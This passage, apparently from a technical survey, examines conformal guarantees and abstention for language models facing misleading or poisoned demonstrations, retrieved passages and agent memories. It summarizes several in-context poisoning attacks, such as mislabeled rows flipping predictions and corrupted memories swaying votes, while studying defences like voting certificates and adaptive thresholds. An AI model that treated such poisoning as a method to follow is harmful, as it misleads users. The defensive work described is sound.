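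3. Apply the largest threshold among the plausible kinds.

The right answer can be missing only if the classifier's set omits the true kind or the true kind's threshold excludes the answer. Each happens at most 5% of the time, so coverage is at least 90%. This guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average across kinds, whereas the largest-threshold rule guarantees coverage for each kind. A per-kind guarantee here would require the classifier's set to contain the true kind at least 95% of the time for every kind.

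In their experiments, the kinds were the 12 combinations of temperature and numerical precision, not demonstrations. The table gives the average number of options per set across eight models, all deployed in the four-bit format at a temperature of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Own threshold | Largest threshold | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileActions | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| DBPedia-14 | 1.61 | 1.99 | 3.30 |
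| CommonsenseQA | 2.04 | 2.09 | 3.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.11 | 7.45 | 8.58 |

Average coverage on each benchmark was 91% to 92% with the largest threshold and 95% to 97% with the two-stage method. The two-stage method is meant to be more selective, but its stricter first stage enlarged the sets more than ruling out kinds shrank them. For Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14, its sets contained an average of 10.8 of the 14 classes, compared with 3.5 for the matched threshold.

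For most models, the largest threshold gave sets nearly the same size as the matched threshold did, partly because the setting that Doula and Mühlhäuser deployed must already have had one of the highest thresholds. The same rule would enlarge the sets more in a setting with a much lower threshold. Computing one threshold from all 12 settings combined gave smaller sets but too little coverage in this setting, only 69% on MMLU-Pro.

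The operator can usually tell what kind of demonstrations a user sent by reading the prompt, which shows the number of examples and the balance of their labels. The two-stage method would be more useful for properties that the prompt doesn't reveal, such as whether the labels are right, but it needs calibration prompts for which the operator already knows those properties.

All three rules also need a complete list of the kinds of demonstrations users might send. If the calibration prompts include only correct and swapped labels and a user sends nonsense labels such as "foo", none of the guarantees applies. Even the largest threshold on the list could be too strict.

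### What recalibration cost in Hu and Su's experiment

Hu and Su measured the drawbacks of this repair for their transcripts of speakers who agree on a wrong answer. They recalibrated the combined four-model system on questions accompanied by such transcripts. Each question had its own transcript, whose speakers favored a wrong option for that question, so the system was calibrated for a kind of context and not for one fixed text. The low-confidence group in the table is the second-lowest tenth of questions by the probability that the system gave the right answer on its own.

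| | No transcript, original threshold | Wrong transcript, original threshold | Wrong transcript, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Coverage in the low-confidence group | 87.3% | 47.4% | 83.9% |
| Questions answered without a human | 44.6% | 9.2% | 3.6% |

To bring coverage back to 90%, the system had to lower the probability threshold for keeping an option from 0.103 to 0.009. The average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the 4 options. Since the system answers only when one option remains, it passed more than 96% of the questions to a human. Most of the drop in the answer rate from 44.6% came from the transcripts, which had already reduced it to 9.2% under the old threshold.

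The new threshold prevented many harmful answers. Among questions where the transcript had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, the share it answered wrongly without a human fell from 12.1% to 2.6%. Tightening the original calibration to a 5% error level, with no transcripts in the calibration data, reduced this share to 1.9%. But the sets then averaged 3.3 options, the system answered only 2.6% of questions, and coverage in the corresponding low-confidence group was still 21 points below its 95% target.

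Hu and Su object that if a defender could tell which questions would come with a misleading transcript, they would already have detected the attack and could drop those questions. This objection is weaker for demonstrations, because the operator can see them and rerun the calibration questions with them, without judging whether they are misleading. How much recalibration changes the threshold depends on how much the context harms the model. Gemma kept its 90% coverage under the wrong transcripts, so recalibrating it would have changed its threshold very little.

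If keeping the guarantee would make the model abstain too often, the operator could lower the guaranteed probability of a correct answer instead. Cherian and colleagues did this with the method that deletes doubtful claims from a response. With a fixed 90% guarantee, the method kept 24% of the claims on average, or 39% with an improved confidence score. They then let the guaranteed probability vary between prompts, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims in each response. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the remaining text was fully correct. A system that adapted this method to demonstrations could give an answer and report that, with these examples in the prompt, such answers are right about 70% of the time.

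## Limiting the influence of demonstrations on the answer

Recalibration can't protect against a user who tailors new demonstrations to each question. An operator can instead limit how far demonstrations may move the answer from that of the zero-shot model, whose errors are already known.

### Early exit with a zero-shot fallback

Wynn and colleagues built a system that uses the context only when the model becomes confident enough while reading it. For a prompt with demonstrations, it works like this:

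1. From the middle layer onward, decode a prediction at each layer. The confidence is the highest probability that the layer gives to any label.
2. Return the prediction of the first layer whose confidence reaches a threshold λ.
3. If no layer reaches λ, ignore the context, run the model zero-shot and return that answer.

Suppose the confidence threshold λ is 0.8 and the model has 32 layers. If layers 16 and 17 have confidences of 0.60 and 0.70, and layer 18 gives "sports" a probability of 0.85, the system returns "sports" and skips the last 14 layers. Stopping early saves time and can also improve the answer, because much of the harm from false demonstrations occurs in the later layers. The system never exits in the first half of the network, where the models were often confident in wrong answers.

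This system always answers. The threshold determines how often it relies on the context, not how often it abstains. To choose λ, Wynn and colleagues compare the system with the zero-shot model on each calibration case:

relative loss = (1 if the system is wrong, else 0) − (1 if the zero-shot model is wrong, else 0).

The loss is 1 when the context turns a right answer wrong, −1 when it corrects a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the system's error rate minus the zero-shot error rate, and the operator wants to keep that difference below a limit ε. If the zero-shot model is wrong on 20% of questions and ε is 5%, the system may be wrong on up to 25%.

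The average loss can rise or fall as λ increases, so Wynn and colleagues choose λ by Learn-then-Test. Their version of the test requires losses between 0 and 1, and earlier early-exit methods met this requirement by replacing negative losses with zero. Suppose at some threshold the context corrects 120 of 1,000 calibration answers and makes 80 correct ones wrong. The system is 4 percentage points more accurate than the zero-shot model, but once negative losses are replaced with zero, its average loss is 8%, which exceeds a 5% limit.

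Wynn and colleagues rescale both the loss and the limit instead:

new loss = (relative loss + 1) / 2, new limit = (ε + 1) / 2.

Rescaling turns the average loss of −0.04 into 0.48 and the limit of 0.05 into 0.525. If the true average were 0.525, the chance of seeing 0.48 or less in 1,000 cases would be under 2%, by a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities, so the threshold passes a test at the 10% level. With 100 cases in the same proportions, the inequality only shows that this chance is at most about 67%, and the threshold fails. Rescaling preserves the credit for corrected answers but halves the distance between the observed loss and the limit, so the operator needs a fairly large calibration set.

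### Results with correct and incorrect demonstrations

Wynn and colleagues tested the method on eight classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and news topics, with four Llama models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had memorized parts of the datasets, and most prompts would have been too easy with the original labels, so the researchers replaced the labels with words such as "river" and "stone" and explained in the prompt what each word stood for. Half of the contexts had correct demonstrations and half had permuted labels. A ninth task used T5-Large, an older model, to answer questions about passages that either contained the answer or suggested a wrong one.

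Over 100 repetitions, the average relative loss stayed within the limit for every model and task, and also when 10%, 75%, 90% or 95% of the demonstrations were correct. In each of these tests, the calibration and test prompts had the same mix of correct and incorrect demonstrations, as the guarantee assumes. The results confirm the guarantee under that assumption, but the tests did not cover a mix that changes after calibration.

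At ε = 5%, rescaling used 53% fewer layers on average than clipping on the classification tasks, and up to 81.8% fewer on the passage task. These savings are relative to clipping, which is very conservative, not to a single run of the full model. A fallback also adds computation, because the system has to run the model again without the context.

On the passage task, the system fell back to the zero-shot answer on 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. When it did so on questions with misleading passages, the zero-shot answer was better 71% of the time. But with λ set to 0.5, the zero-shot model did better than early exit on about 20% of the questions with misleading passages. The fallback therefore seems to prevent only a small part of the harm.

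### When the average hides harmful contexts

The guarantee covers the average loss over the mix of correct and incorrect demonstrations used for calibration. Wynn and colleagues point out that the loss on incorrect demonstrations alone can exceed the limit, and in some of their experiments it did, even with clipping. For example, suppose correct demonstrations lower the error rate by 10 points and incorrect ones raise it by 16. If both are equally common, the average rise is 3 points, which meets a 5% limit, but the error rate for users with incorrect demonstrations is still 16 points higher. Like other marginal guarantees, this one can also fail if the mix changes.

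Wynn and colleagues also warn that the method gives no strong guarantee for particular worst-case prompts. Whether it falls back depends on the model's confidence after reading the context, so a context that makes the model confidently wrong by the middle layers never triggers the fallback.

### Answering only when the zero-shot answer agrees

An operator can avoid depending on the mix by letting demonstrations block an answer but never supply one. No published work appears to state this rule for user demonstrations, so the rule and proof below are derived here, and the method is untested.

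1. Calibrate an ordinary zero-shot abstention system by conformal risk control, so that its joint error is at most α.
2. Give that system each new question without the demonstrations. If it abstains, abstain.
3. Otherwise, run the model again with the demonstrations. If the two answers agree, return the zero-shot answer. If they differ, abstain.

To see why the error bound survives, let Z(x) be 1 if the zero-shot system answers question x and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let D(x, d) be the same quantity for the new system with demonstrations d. The new system answers only questions that the zero-shot system also answers, and it gives the same answers. So D(x, d) ≤ Z(x) for every question and every set of demonstrations, and

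P(new system answers and is wrong) ≤ P(zero-shot system answers and is wrong) ≤ α.

The inequality D(x, d) ≤ Z(x) holds for each question separately, however the user chose d, even if they had already seen the question, the model's weights and the calibration data. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and includes a demonstration that names Sydney as the seat of government. The zero-shot answer is Canberra and the answer with the demonstration is Sydney, so the system abstains. Trying other demonstrations can't produce a wrong answer unless the zero-shot system would have given it. This requires the operator to store the zero-shot answer or generate it without randomness, since otherwise a user could retry until a wrong zero-shot answer came up.

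The two-worlds argument doesn't rule this out, because it allows demonstrations to change which answers are right and to change the model's answers without limit. Here the right answers must stay the same, and the demonstrations can only remove answers.

The questions must also resemble those in the calibration set. If people mostly add demonstrations to hard questions, on which the zero-shot system has a joint error of 20%, the new system's joint error on those questions can also be 20%. Reweighting can help here because only the mix of questions has changed.

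*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests a looser rule on small models that answer from retrieved passages. The model answers each question once with the passages and once without them, and in the run without them it rates its confidence from 0 to 100. If that confidence is at least 50, the system uses the answer from the passages when the two answers match and abstains when they conflict. Below 50, it uses the answer from the passages without comparing the two.

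The looser rule lets passages supply facts the model lacks, but it doesn't limit the context's influence on the questions the model is least able to answer alone. Suppose a zero-shot system answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 8 of them wrong and abstains on the other 20. Under the looser rule, a misleading context could add 20 wrong answers and raise the joint error from 8% to 28%. The stricter rule keeps the joint error at or below 8%.

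The looser rule for comparing free-text answers counts two as matching if their word-overlap score is at least 0.8, and then returns the one based on the passages. This could replace a correct zero-shot answer with a wrong one. For example, "Signed in Paris on 3 September 1783" and the same phrase with "1784" share six of seven words and score 0.86. The proof above therefore requires the system to return the zero-shot answer.

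### Why selective error can still rise

The rule limits joint error but not selective error. If the zero-shot system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 8 wrong, its joint error is 8% and its selective error is 10%. If the demonstrations then change all 72 right answers and leave the 8 wrong ones unchanged, the system gives only the 8 wrong answers. The joint error is still 8%, but the selective error is 100%.

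The operator can limit this problem by watching the answer rate, because

selective error ≤ zero-shot joint error / answer rate with demonstrations.

In the example, at most 8 answers can be wrong however many the demonstrations block:

| Answers given, out of 100 questions | Highest possible selective error |
|---|---|
| 80 | 10% |
| 60 | 13% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 8 | 100% |

Measuring the answer rate doesn't require labels. An operator who wants a selective error of at most 10% could calibrate the zero-shot system to a joint error of 5% and withdraw the guarantee for any large group of prompts with an answer rate below 50%. This won't work for someone who asks ten questions, which are too few to estimate either rate.

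Harmless contexts should block relatively few answers. When Zhang and colleagues added meaningless text to questions, leading models changed their predictions on only a small fraction of them. Each of those changes could leave the user without an answer, even if the change would have corrected a mistake.

### What demonstrations can no longer do

Under the agreement rule, demonstrations can't increase the number of questions the system answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right zero-shot, and good demonstrations raise this to 85 by correcting 15 mistakes. The system abstains on those 15 questions because the corrected answers differ from the zero-shot ones.

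The rule also works poorly for the support team that calls a message "urgent" only if it mentions a refund. When the team's definition and the ordinary one disagree, the system abstains if the model follows the demonstrations, and may give an answer that is wrong by the team's definition if the model ignores them. Labels such as "keep" and "discard" never match "positive" and "negative", so the system would always abstain unless the operator knew how to translate them.

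The rule at least takes only two runs per question, whereas recalibrating for a new set of demonstrations takes about 1,000. It suits a service whose task is fixed and whose users add examples out of habit, but not one whose users need to define the task themselves.

### Voting over separate groups

If most demonstrations are sound and only a few are corrupt, as can happen when many people contribute to a shared pool, the operator can let the model learn from them while limiting the effect of each one. The operator splits the demonstrations into separate groups, runs the model once with each group, and takes the majority answer. The idea comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which trained a separate image classifier on each part of a dataset and combined their predictions by vote.

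Separating the groups matters because one bad example can change a prediction when a model sees all the examples together. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) found that one mislabeled copy of the row being classified flipped 53% of one model's correct predictions and 65% of another's. With voting, a bad example can change only its own group's vote.

Say there are 30 demonstrations in 15 groups of two, and the vote is 12 to 3 for answer A over answer B. A corrupt demonstration can at worst move one vote from A to B, which shrinks the lead by two. Four corrupt demonstrations could reduce the vote to 8 to 7, so A would still win. Five could make it 7 to 8. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, give the general condition: the winner is safe from k changes if

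votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1.

With a lead of 9 votes, the answer can tolerate k = 4 corrupted demonstrations. If eight demonstrations are split into eight groups, it can tolerate at most three, and only if all eight votes agree. Each run then uses just one example, which may be too few for the model to learn the task. Larger groups give the model more examples to learn from but reduce the number of votes.

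If an attacker can insert or delete demonstrations, the operator shouldn't assign them to groups by position, because inserting one at the top would push many others into different groups and could change many votes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a version of Levine and Feizi's method that assigns each example to a group by hashing its content, so adding an example leaves the others where they were. The paper also shows that if its conjecture is true, this kind of voting can tolerate as much corruption as any method could, up to a constant factor.

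The condition allows for one bad label flipping any group's vote, which is often stricter than necessary. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows how to get tighter certificates by inspecting the classifiers to determine how many label changes each vote can withstand. This inspection would be much harder for a large language model.

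Random samples can replace fixed groups. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies classifiers trained on random subsets of the data, optionally with added noise. To apply sampling to prompts, suppose an operator repeatedly draws 5 demonstrations from a pool of 100 that contains 4 corrupt ones. About 19% of the samples will include a corrupt demonstration, so corruption can't change the winning answer if it leads by more than 38 percentage points. The operator would also have to allow for error in estimating the lead from a limited number of samples.

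All of these methods multiply the computation needed to answer a question, so 15 groups require 15 runs of the model. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2023) splits demonstrations in the same way to protect private information in them, and notes that computation grows with the number of groups.

### Voting on free-text answers

Votes are harder to count when a model can phrase the same answer in several ways. Suppose ten honest groups give the right answer in five different wordings, two groups each, and three corrupt groups repeat one wrong sentence. If only identical sentences are counted together, the wrong answer wins with three votes because each correct wording gets only two.

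*SMSR* (2026) measured this effect in AI agents with corrupted memories. The attack succeeded in 93.3% of 15 scenarios when the system counted identical strings, but in only 13.3% when it counted verdicts, which group responses with the same meaning. Fifteen scenarios give only a rough estimate, but both figures come from the same model runs, so the difference is due to the counting method.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for systems that answer from retrieved passages. The method extracts keywords from the model's response to each group of passages and keeps those that appear in enough of the responses. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords alone. A second version combines the next-token probabilities from each group.

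On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, their system answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Their system was also guaranteed to answer 38% correctly whatever an attacker put in a limited number of passages, while the ordinary system had no such guarantee. The evaluation mainly tested small attacks, such as one malicious passage among ten.

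### From a stable answer to a correct one

A voting certificate shows that a few corruptions can't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) studies a stronger guarantee, under which a prediction is correct as long as at most a stated fraction of the data is corrupt. Like PQ learning, this guarantee requires the true rule to belong to a known class.

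Calibration can also connect votes with errors, by a derivation similar to the one for the agreement rule. The operator uses clean demonstrations to find a lead t at which the voting system's joint error is at most α. To tolerate k corrupt demonstrations in deployment, the system answers only if the lead is at least t + 2k.

If the system answers despite k corruptions, clean demonstrations would have produced the same winner with a lead of at least t. The calibrated system would therefore also have given any such wrong answer with clean demonstrations, so the joint error stays at or below α. If t is 3 and the operator wants to tolerate two corruptions, the system needs a lead of 7 to answer, such as 11 votes to 4. As before, corruption can lower the answer rate and raise the selective error.

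Some operators may care more about preventing one dangerous answer than about keeping the answer the same. Ghitu and Wicker calculate how many changes an attacker needs to produce a specific output. If the vote is 8 to 7, moving one vote can make the runner-up win, but a third answer that starts with no votes needs at least five changes to tie. Their guarantees cover corrupted training data, not prompts. They also acknowledge that running many models makes generation slow.

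### When one user supplies every demonstration

Voting relies on most groups being sound, which a single user can easily prevent. If all 30 demonstrations follow the same false rule, the vote may be 15 to 0 for a wrong answer. The certificate would correctly guarantee that changing any seven demonstrations can't alter the result, but that doesn't help when all 30 are bad.

Xiang and colleagues state the corresponding condition for retrieval, which is that robust answers are possible only when useful passages outnumber malicious ones. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proves a similar limit for training data. Learning with certificates is possible if the share of corrupted examples shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. If the attacker controls a constant share, then for some classes of simple rules, the attacker can make the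 learner wrong on nearly every targeted question.

Even a few corrupt examples can leave the intended task ambiguous. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, studied systems that infer a text transformation from examples, such as turning "Ada Lovelace" into "Ada". Suppose two possible rules give different results on four of eight examples. Someone who can change any two examples can produce the same eight examples whichever rule the user had in mind. A deterministic system will infer the same rule in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

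Si and Zhang also found that voting helps only when the clean examples produce a clear lead. On one public benchmark, voting kept 92.2% accuracy under attack. On another, the lead was usually about one vote, and an attacker who knew the groups drove accuracy to zero. Voting may also fail when each demonstration illustrates a different part of a task, because no small group contains enough information to infer the whole task.

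Checking demonstrations for contradictions doesn't help when they all follow the same false rule. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), for example, keeps the largest set of retrieved documents that don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked ones. *PRA-RAG*, by Tan, Zheng and colleagues, also combines retrieved texts in a way that gives a provable guarantee, but a method that relies on sound texts in the prompt can't work if the user supplies only bad ones.

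No method appears to certify an ordinary language model's answers against arbitrary demonstrations while still letting the model learn from them. The closest theoretical result on in-context learning, *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026), makes much stronger assumptions. It bounds the error of a simplified one-layer transformer on linear regression when the distribution of tasks moves by a limited distance. The distance the transformer can tolerate grows with the square root of the size of its attention heads. Tests on 21 real models agreed with the theory only qualitatively, and the bound does not limit what a user can write in a prompt.

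Voting can still protect against a single user if the operator supplies most of the demonstrations. Suppose 26 of the 30 come from the operator and four from the user. If the vote is 12 to 3, the user's four demonstrations can't have decided the answer, however misleading they are, and they can't have corrected a mistake in it either.

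## Correcting the threshold from feedback during use

An operator who finds out afterwards which answers were right can correct the threshold while the system is running. The two-worlds argument applies only if the operator never learns a right answer for a prompt with the new context, so it no longer holds once there is such feedback. But the system can give wrong answers before a correction takes effect, so such corrections limit errors over a long run of questions, not on any particular one.

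### Adaptive conformal inference

The basic method comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The operator aims for an error level α, but the system sets its threshold for question t using a working level αₜ, which changes over time. After each question, the operator checks the answer and updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a fixed step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. Lowering the level loosens the threshold and enlarges the sets. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the level does not change overall when the system misses 10% of the time.

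By convention, the threshold is infinite if the level falls below 0, so the set contains every option and can't miss, and the set is empty if the level exceeds 1, so it always misses.

These conventions keep the level between −γ and 1 + γ. A single step can't take it from 0 or above to below −γ, and once it is negative, the next set can't miss, so the level rises. The same reasoning applies at the upper end. Adding up the first T updates gives

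αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(Tα − number of misses), with t = T,

and therefore

miss rate − α = (α₁ − final level) / (Tγ).

The numerator can't be larger in size than max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ, so the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof only adds up the updates, with no assumptions about how the questions, contexts or scores arise. The bound therefore holds for every sequence of them, even if users choose their demonstrations after seeing the current threshold.

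With a step of 0.01 and a starting level of 10%, the bound is 91/T. After 1,000 checked answers it is about 0.09, which allows a miss rate as high as 19%. After 20 it is 4.55, which is uninformative because two rates can't differ by more than 1. The bound is tighter if we only limit how far the miss rate can rise above 10%. The level starts at 0.10 and can't fall below −0.01, so the excess is at most 0.11/(0.01T) = 11/T. The miss rate is therefore at most 11.1% after 1,000 checked answers, but could be as high as 65% after 20.

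A larger step gives protection sooner, because the number of misses is at most αT + 1 + α/γ. With a step of 0.1, this bound allows 4 misses in 20 questions instead of 13. However, one miss would then lower the level from 10% to 1%, and a second would make the system return every option for the next eight questions.

Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone. Coverage with a fixed threshold fell well below 90% when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method stayed close to 90%. Vote totals suit this method because the true figures soon become public.

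### When no finite threshold works

Suppose a user's demonstrations confuse the model so badly that the set misses the right answer whenever the threshold is finite. The level starts at 10% and, with a step of 0.01, falls below zero after 12 misses in a row. After that, the system returns every option on about nine questions out of ten and misses the right answer on the rest. Coverage approaches 90%, as the bound requires, but none of the sets is useful.

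The update also works for abstention if errₜ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and the system abstains whenever the level is negative. Abstentions never count as errors, so limiting joint error requires feedback only on the answers given. In World B, where every answer under the new context is wrong, the system ends up answering about 10% of questions, so its joint error is about 10% and its selective error is 100%. The bound holds there only because the system can abstain. In World A, where every answer is right, the level keeps rising and the system can eventually answer everything.

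*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream.

### Adding similarity weights

Even if the long-run average is right, coverage can be poor just after a change. A natural remedy is to set each threshold mainly from past prompts that resemble the new one. PromptShift-CRC, the method of Opoku and Banahene, combines this idea with the online update:

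1. Convert the new prompt to an embedding and give past prompts more weight the closer their embeddings are to it.
2. If the new prompt is unlike the past prompts, move weight to the most recent ones.
3. Use the weights and the working level to compute a threshold from the past scores.
4. Update the level once the outcome is known.

For a fixed level, Opoku and Banahene apply the bound of Barber and colleagues. If the scores are independent given the prompts, the probability that the new score exceeds the threshold is at most

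α + 2 Σ pₛdₛ,

where pₛ is the weight of past prompt s and dₛ is the total variation distance between its score distribution and the new prompt's. For example, suppose 80% of the weight is on prompts with the same score distribution as the new one and 20% is on prompts at a distance of 0.3. The bound is then 10% + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 22%.

If score distributions change smoothly with the embedding, the weighted distance between embeddings also bounds the extra error, up to a constant. The operator can compute the distance but doesn't know the constant, so this bound is not a certificate. A separate bound for the changing level limits the error relative to that level, not to the target. In the MMLU experiment, that bound's allowance for sampling error alone was about 11.5 percentage points.

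The long-run bound is the same for any weights, because the proof doesn't depend on how the system turns a level into a threshold. Opoku and Banahene conclude that long-run control comes from the update, not the weights. They tested this on five kinds of synthetic stream, with 30 runs of each and a 90% coverage target. The last column of the table gives the miss rate over the 150 steps after each abrupt change.

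| Method | Coverage | Miss rate after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 33.4% | 80.2% |
| Recent prompts, no update | 85.4% | 31.1% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 90.1% | 9.0% |
| Short window of recent prompts, with the update | 90.1% | 8.8% |
| DtACI | 90.9% | 7.9% |

DtACI, which Gibbs and Candès developed in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), runs several step sizes at once and gives more influence to those that perform well. It matched or beat PromptShift-CRC in most settings, without using similarity weights.

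Results on real model outputs were similar. When GPT-2 continued prompts of varying toxicity, the miss rate after a change was 9.5% with PromptShift-CRC, 10.0% with a short window and 9.3% with the longest window. Short windows worked best on the synthetic streams and long ones on the toxicity data. PromptShift-CRC usually performed somewhere between the best and worst windows, so its main advantage is avoiding a badly chosen window.

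On MMLU, every online method met the coverage target, but Qwen2.5-1.5B was so often confidently wrong that the threshold stayed close to 1. If the system abstains whenever the threshold is above 0.5, it would have abstained on at least 99.9% of questions, although the model got 60.5% of them right.

For question answering, these experiments embedded only the question, so two users who asked the same question with opposite demonstrations would get the same similarity weights. Embedding the whole prompt might separate them, but even in these tests the distance between embeddings did not reliably predict errors. On the toxicity data, for example, the prompts least like the past ones had fewer misses than the rest.

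### Learning only from the answers given

Most chatbot users don't supply the right answer, but they may click thumbs up or thumbs down. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies this setting, with a target for selective error. The system learns whether an answer it gave was right, but learns nothing about correctness when it abstains. An adversary may choose each question and its right answer after seeing all the earlier questions, their right answers and the system's responses.

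The ExAUL method keeps a probability for each of 1,000 possible confidence thresholds and draws one threshold at random for each question. Wrong answers and abstentions both count as losses, but wrong answers count much more. Thresholds with larger losses become less likely to be drawn.

One user's mark on an answer gives information about many thresholds. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.7, the system draws a threshold of 0.6 and answers, and the user marks the answer wrong. Any threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same error, and any higher threshold would have made the system abstain.

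The analysis bounds regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight. For T questions and H thresholds, sharing feedback between thresholds gives a bound proportional to √(T ln H). A standard method that uses each click for only one threshold has a bound proportional to √(TH ln H), which is about 32 times larger when H is 1,000.

Lee and colleagues convert the regret bound into a bound on wrong answers. With a 10% target, 30,000 questions and 1,000 thresholds, there is a 95% probability that the number of wrong answers is at most 10% of the answers given plus about 7.5% of all questions. If the system answers half the questions, its selective error is therefore at most about 24%. With only 1,000 questions and the same answer rate, the bound would be above 90%.

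### Results under single and alternating shifts

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, with a smaller model supplying the feedback. In the single-shift test, 15,000 questions from one dataset came before 15,000 from the other. In the alternating test, the dataset changed every 3,000 questions. The target selective error was 10%.

When the questions given to GPT-5.4 switched from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, the standard method's selective error rose sharply, while ExAUL kept it under control. The same happened when the datasets alternated, starting with TriviaQA.

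Starting with Natural Questions exposed a weakness in the confidence score, which measured agreement among repeated answers. GPT-5.4 had the maximum score on 44.5% of these questions, and 14.8% of those answers were wrong. No threshold could separate these wrong answers from the correct ones with the same score, so when the target error rate was below 14.8%, ExAUL moved toward abstaining on every question.

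Lee and colleagues also tested ExAUL on a change in the scoring rule, which is closer to what demonstrations do. Halfway through a stream, they replaced the agreement score with one based on token probabilities. ExAUL brought selective error back toward the target but abstained more. In some cases, the error had not fallen below the target after 30,000 questions, though it came closer with 180,000.

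Error rates differed persistently between the datasets, which the average did not show. In mixed streams of 60,000 questions with a 10% target, selective error was about 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, regardless of the mix. GPT-5.4's overall error rose from 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions to 13.8% when four-fifths did. If prompts with harmful demonstrations replaced Natural Questions, the users who wrote those prompts could get poor answers indefinitely.

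### Detecting a shift without labels

Labels may arrive too late to help, so an operator can also watch for changes in the model's scores. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. The monitor raised an alarm when the distance exceeded a limit set using streams without a shift.

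Across 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the monitor detected 86.8% of shifts without raising an alarm on a matching stream that had no shift. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 inputs. False-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5%. The conditions were easy because all the inputs changed at once, mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones.

User demonstrations may affect only a small share of traffic. In Leong's simulations, the same kind of monitor detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of inputs were shifted. A method called CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share, but only after about 930 inputs, about 37 of them shifted. When harmless traffic came from several sources, the first monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

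An operator can't tell from an alarm how to correct the threshold. Leong tried estimating likelihood-ratio weights after each alarm, but for three of the four classifiers, nearly all the calibration weights ended up at the lowest permitted value. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell by 71.5 percentage points, and reweighting recovered only 1.5 points. On a different shift, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%.

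For user demonstrations, an alarm could show that the scores have changed, but not whether the answers have become worse.

### Certified thresholds and gated updates

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combine monitoring with Learn-then-Test in *SHIFT-JEV*. Their system uses a language model to choose from a list of options and certifies a separate limit on selective error for each known kind of input. For unfamiliar inputs, or after an alarm, it uses the stricter of two certified thresholds. They state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured how often the error exceeded the target.

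With a 10% target, selective error exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests for Qwen3-0.6B and 6 of 27 for Qwen3-4B. The system answered 33% of the shifted questions with Qwen3-0.6B and 60% with Qwen3-4B. With a 5% target, selective error never exceeded the target, but the system answered 0% of the shifted questions with Qwen3-0.6B and 1.4% with Qwen3-4B.

Alarms made the system safer in most streams. When the questions changed to MMLU, selective error with the smaller model exceeded 10% in 44% of streams, compared with 98% for a simpler system that kept its threshold. With the larger model, the figures were 84% and 100%. On one dataset with requests outside the listed options, however, the smaller model did worse after alarms, exceeding the 10% limit in 38% of streams instead of 20%.

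Monitors based on confidence or embeddings detected at most 1% of shifts in how often each answer was correct, while counting the model's predicted labels detected 95% and 99% of the most severe shifts. A label count might also reveal demonstrations that make a model repeat one label, but it couldn't show whether that label was right.

Saeed and colleagues also update the model when labeled data from a new kind of input arrive. They keep an update only if it passes a significance test on 80 new questions and lowers accuracy on earlier kinds of input by no more than 5 points. With the full procedure, Qwen3-0.6B reached a final accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 68.1% for the best standard method. But Qwen3-4B's final accuracy was 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than with the standard methods, partly because these checks rejected gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points that 80 questions were too few to confirm. In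 every run, the checks correctly rejected updates when nothing had changed.

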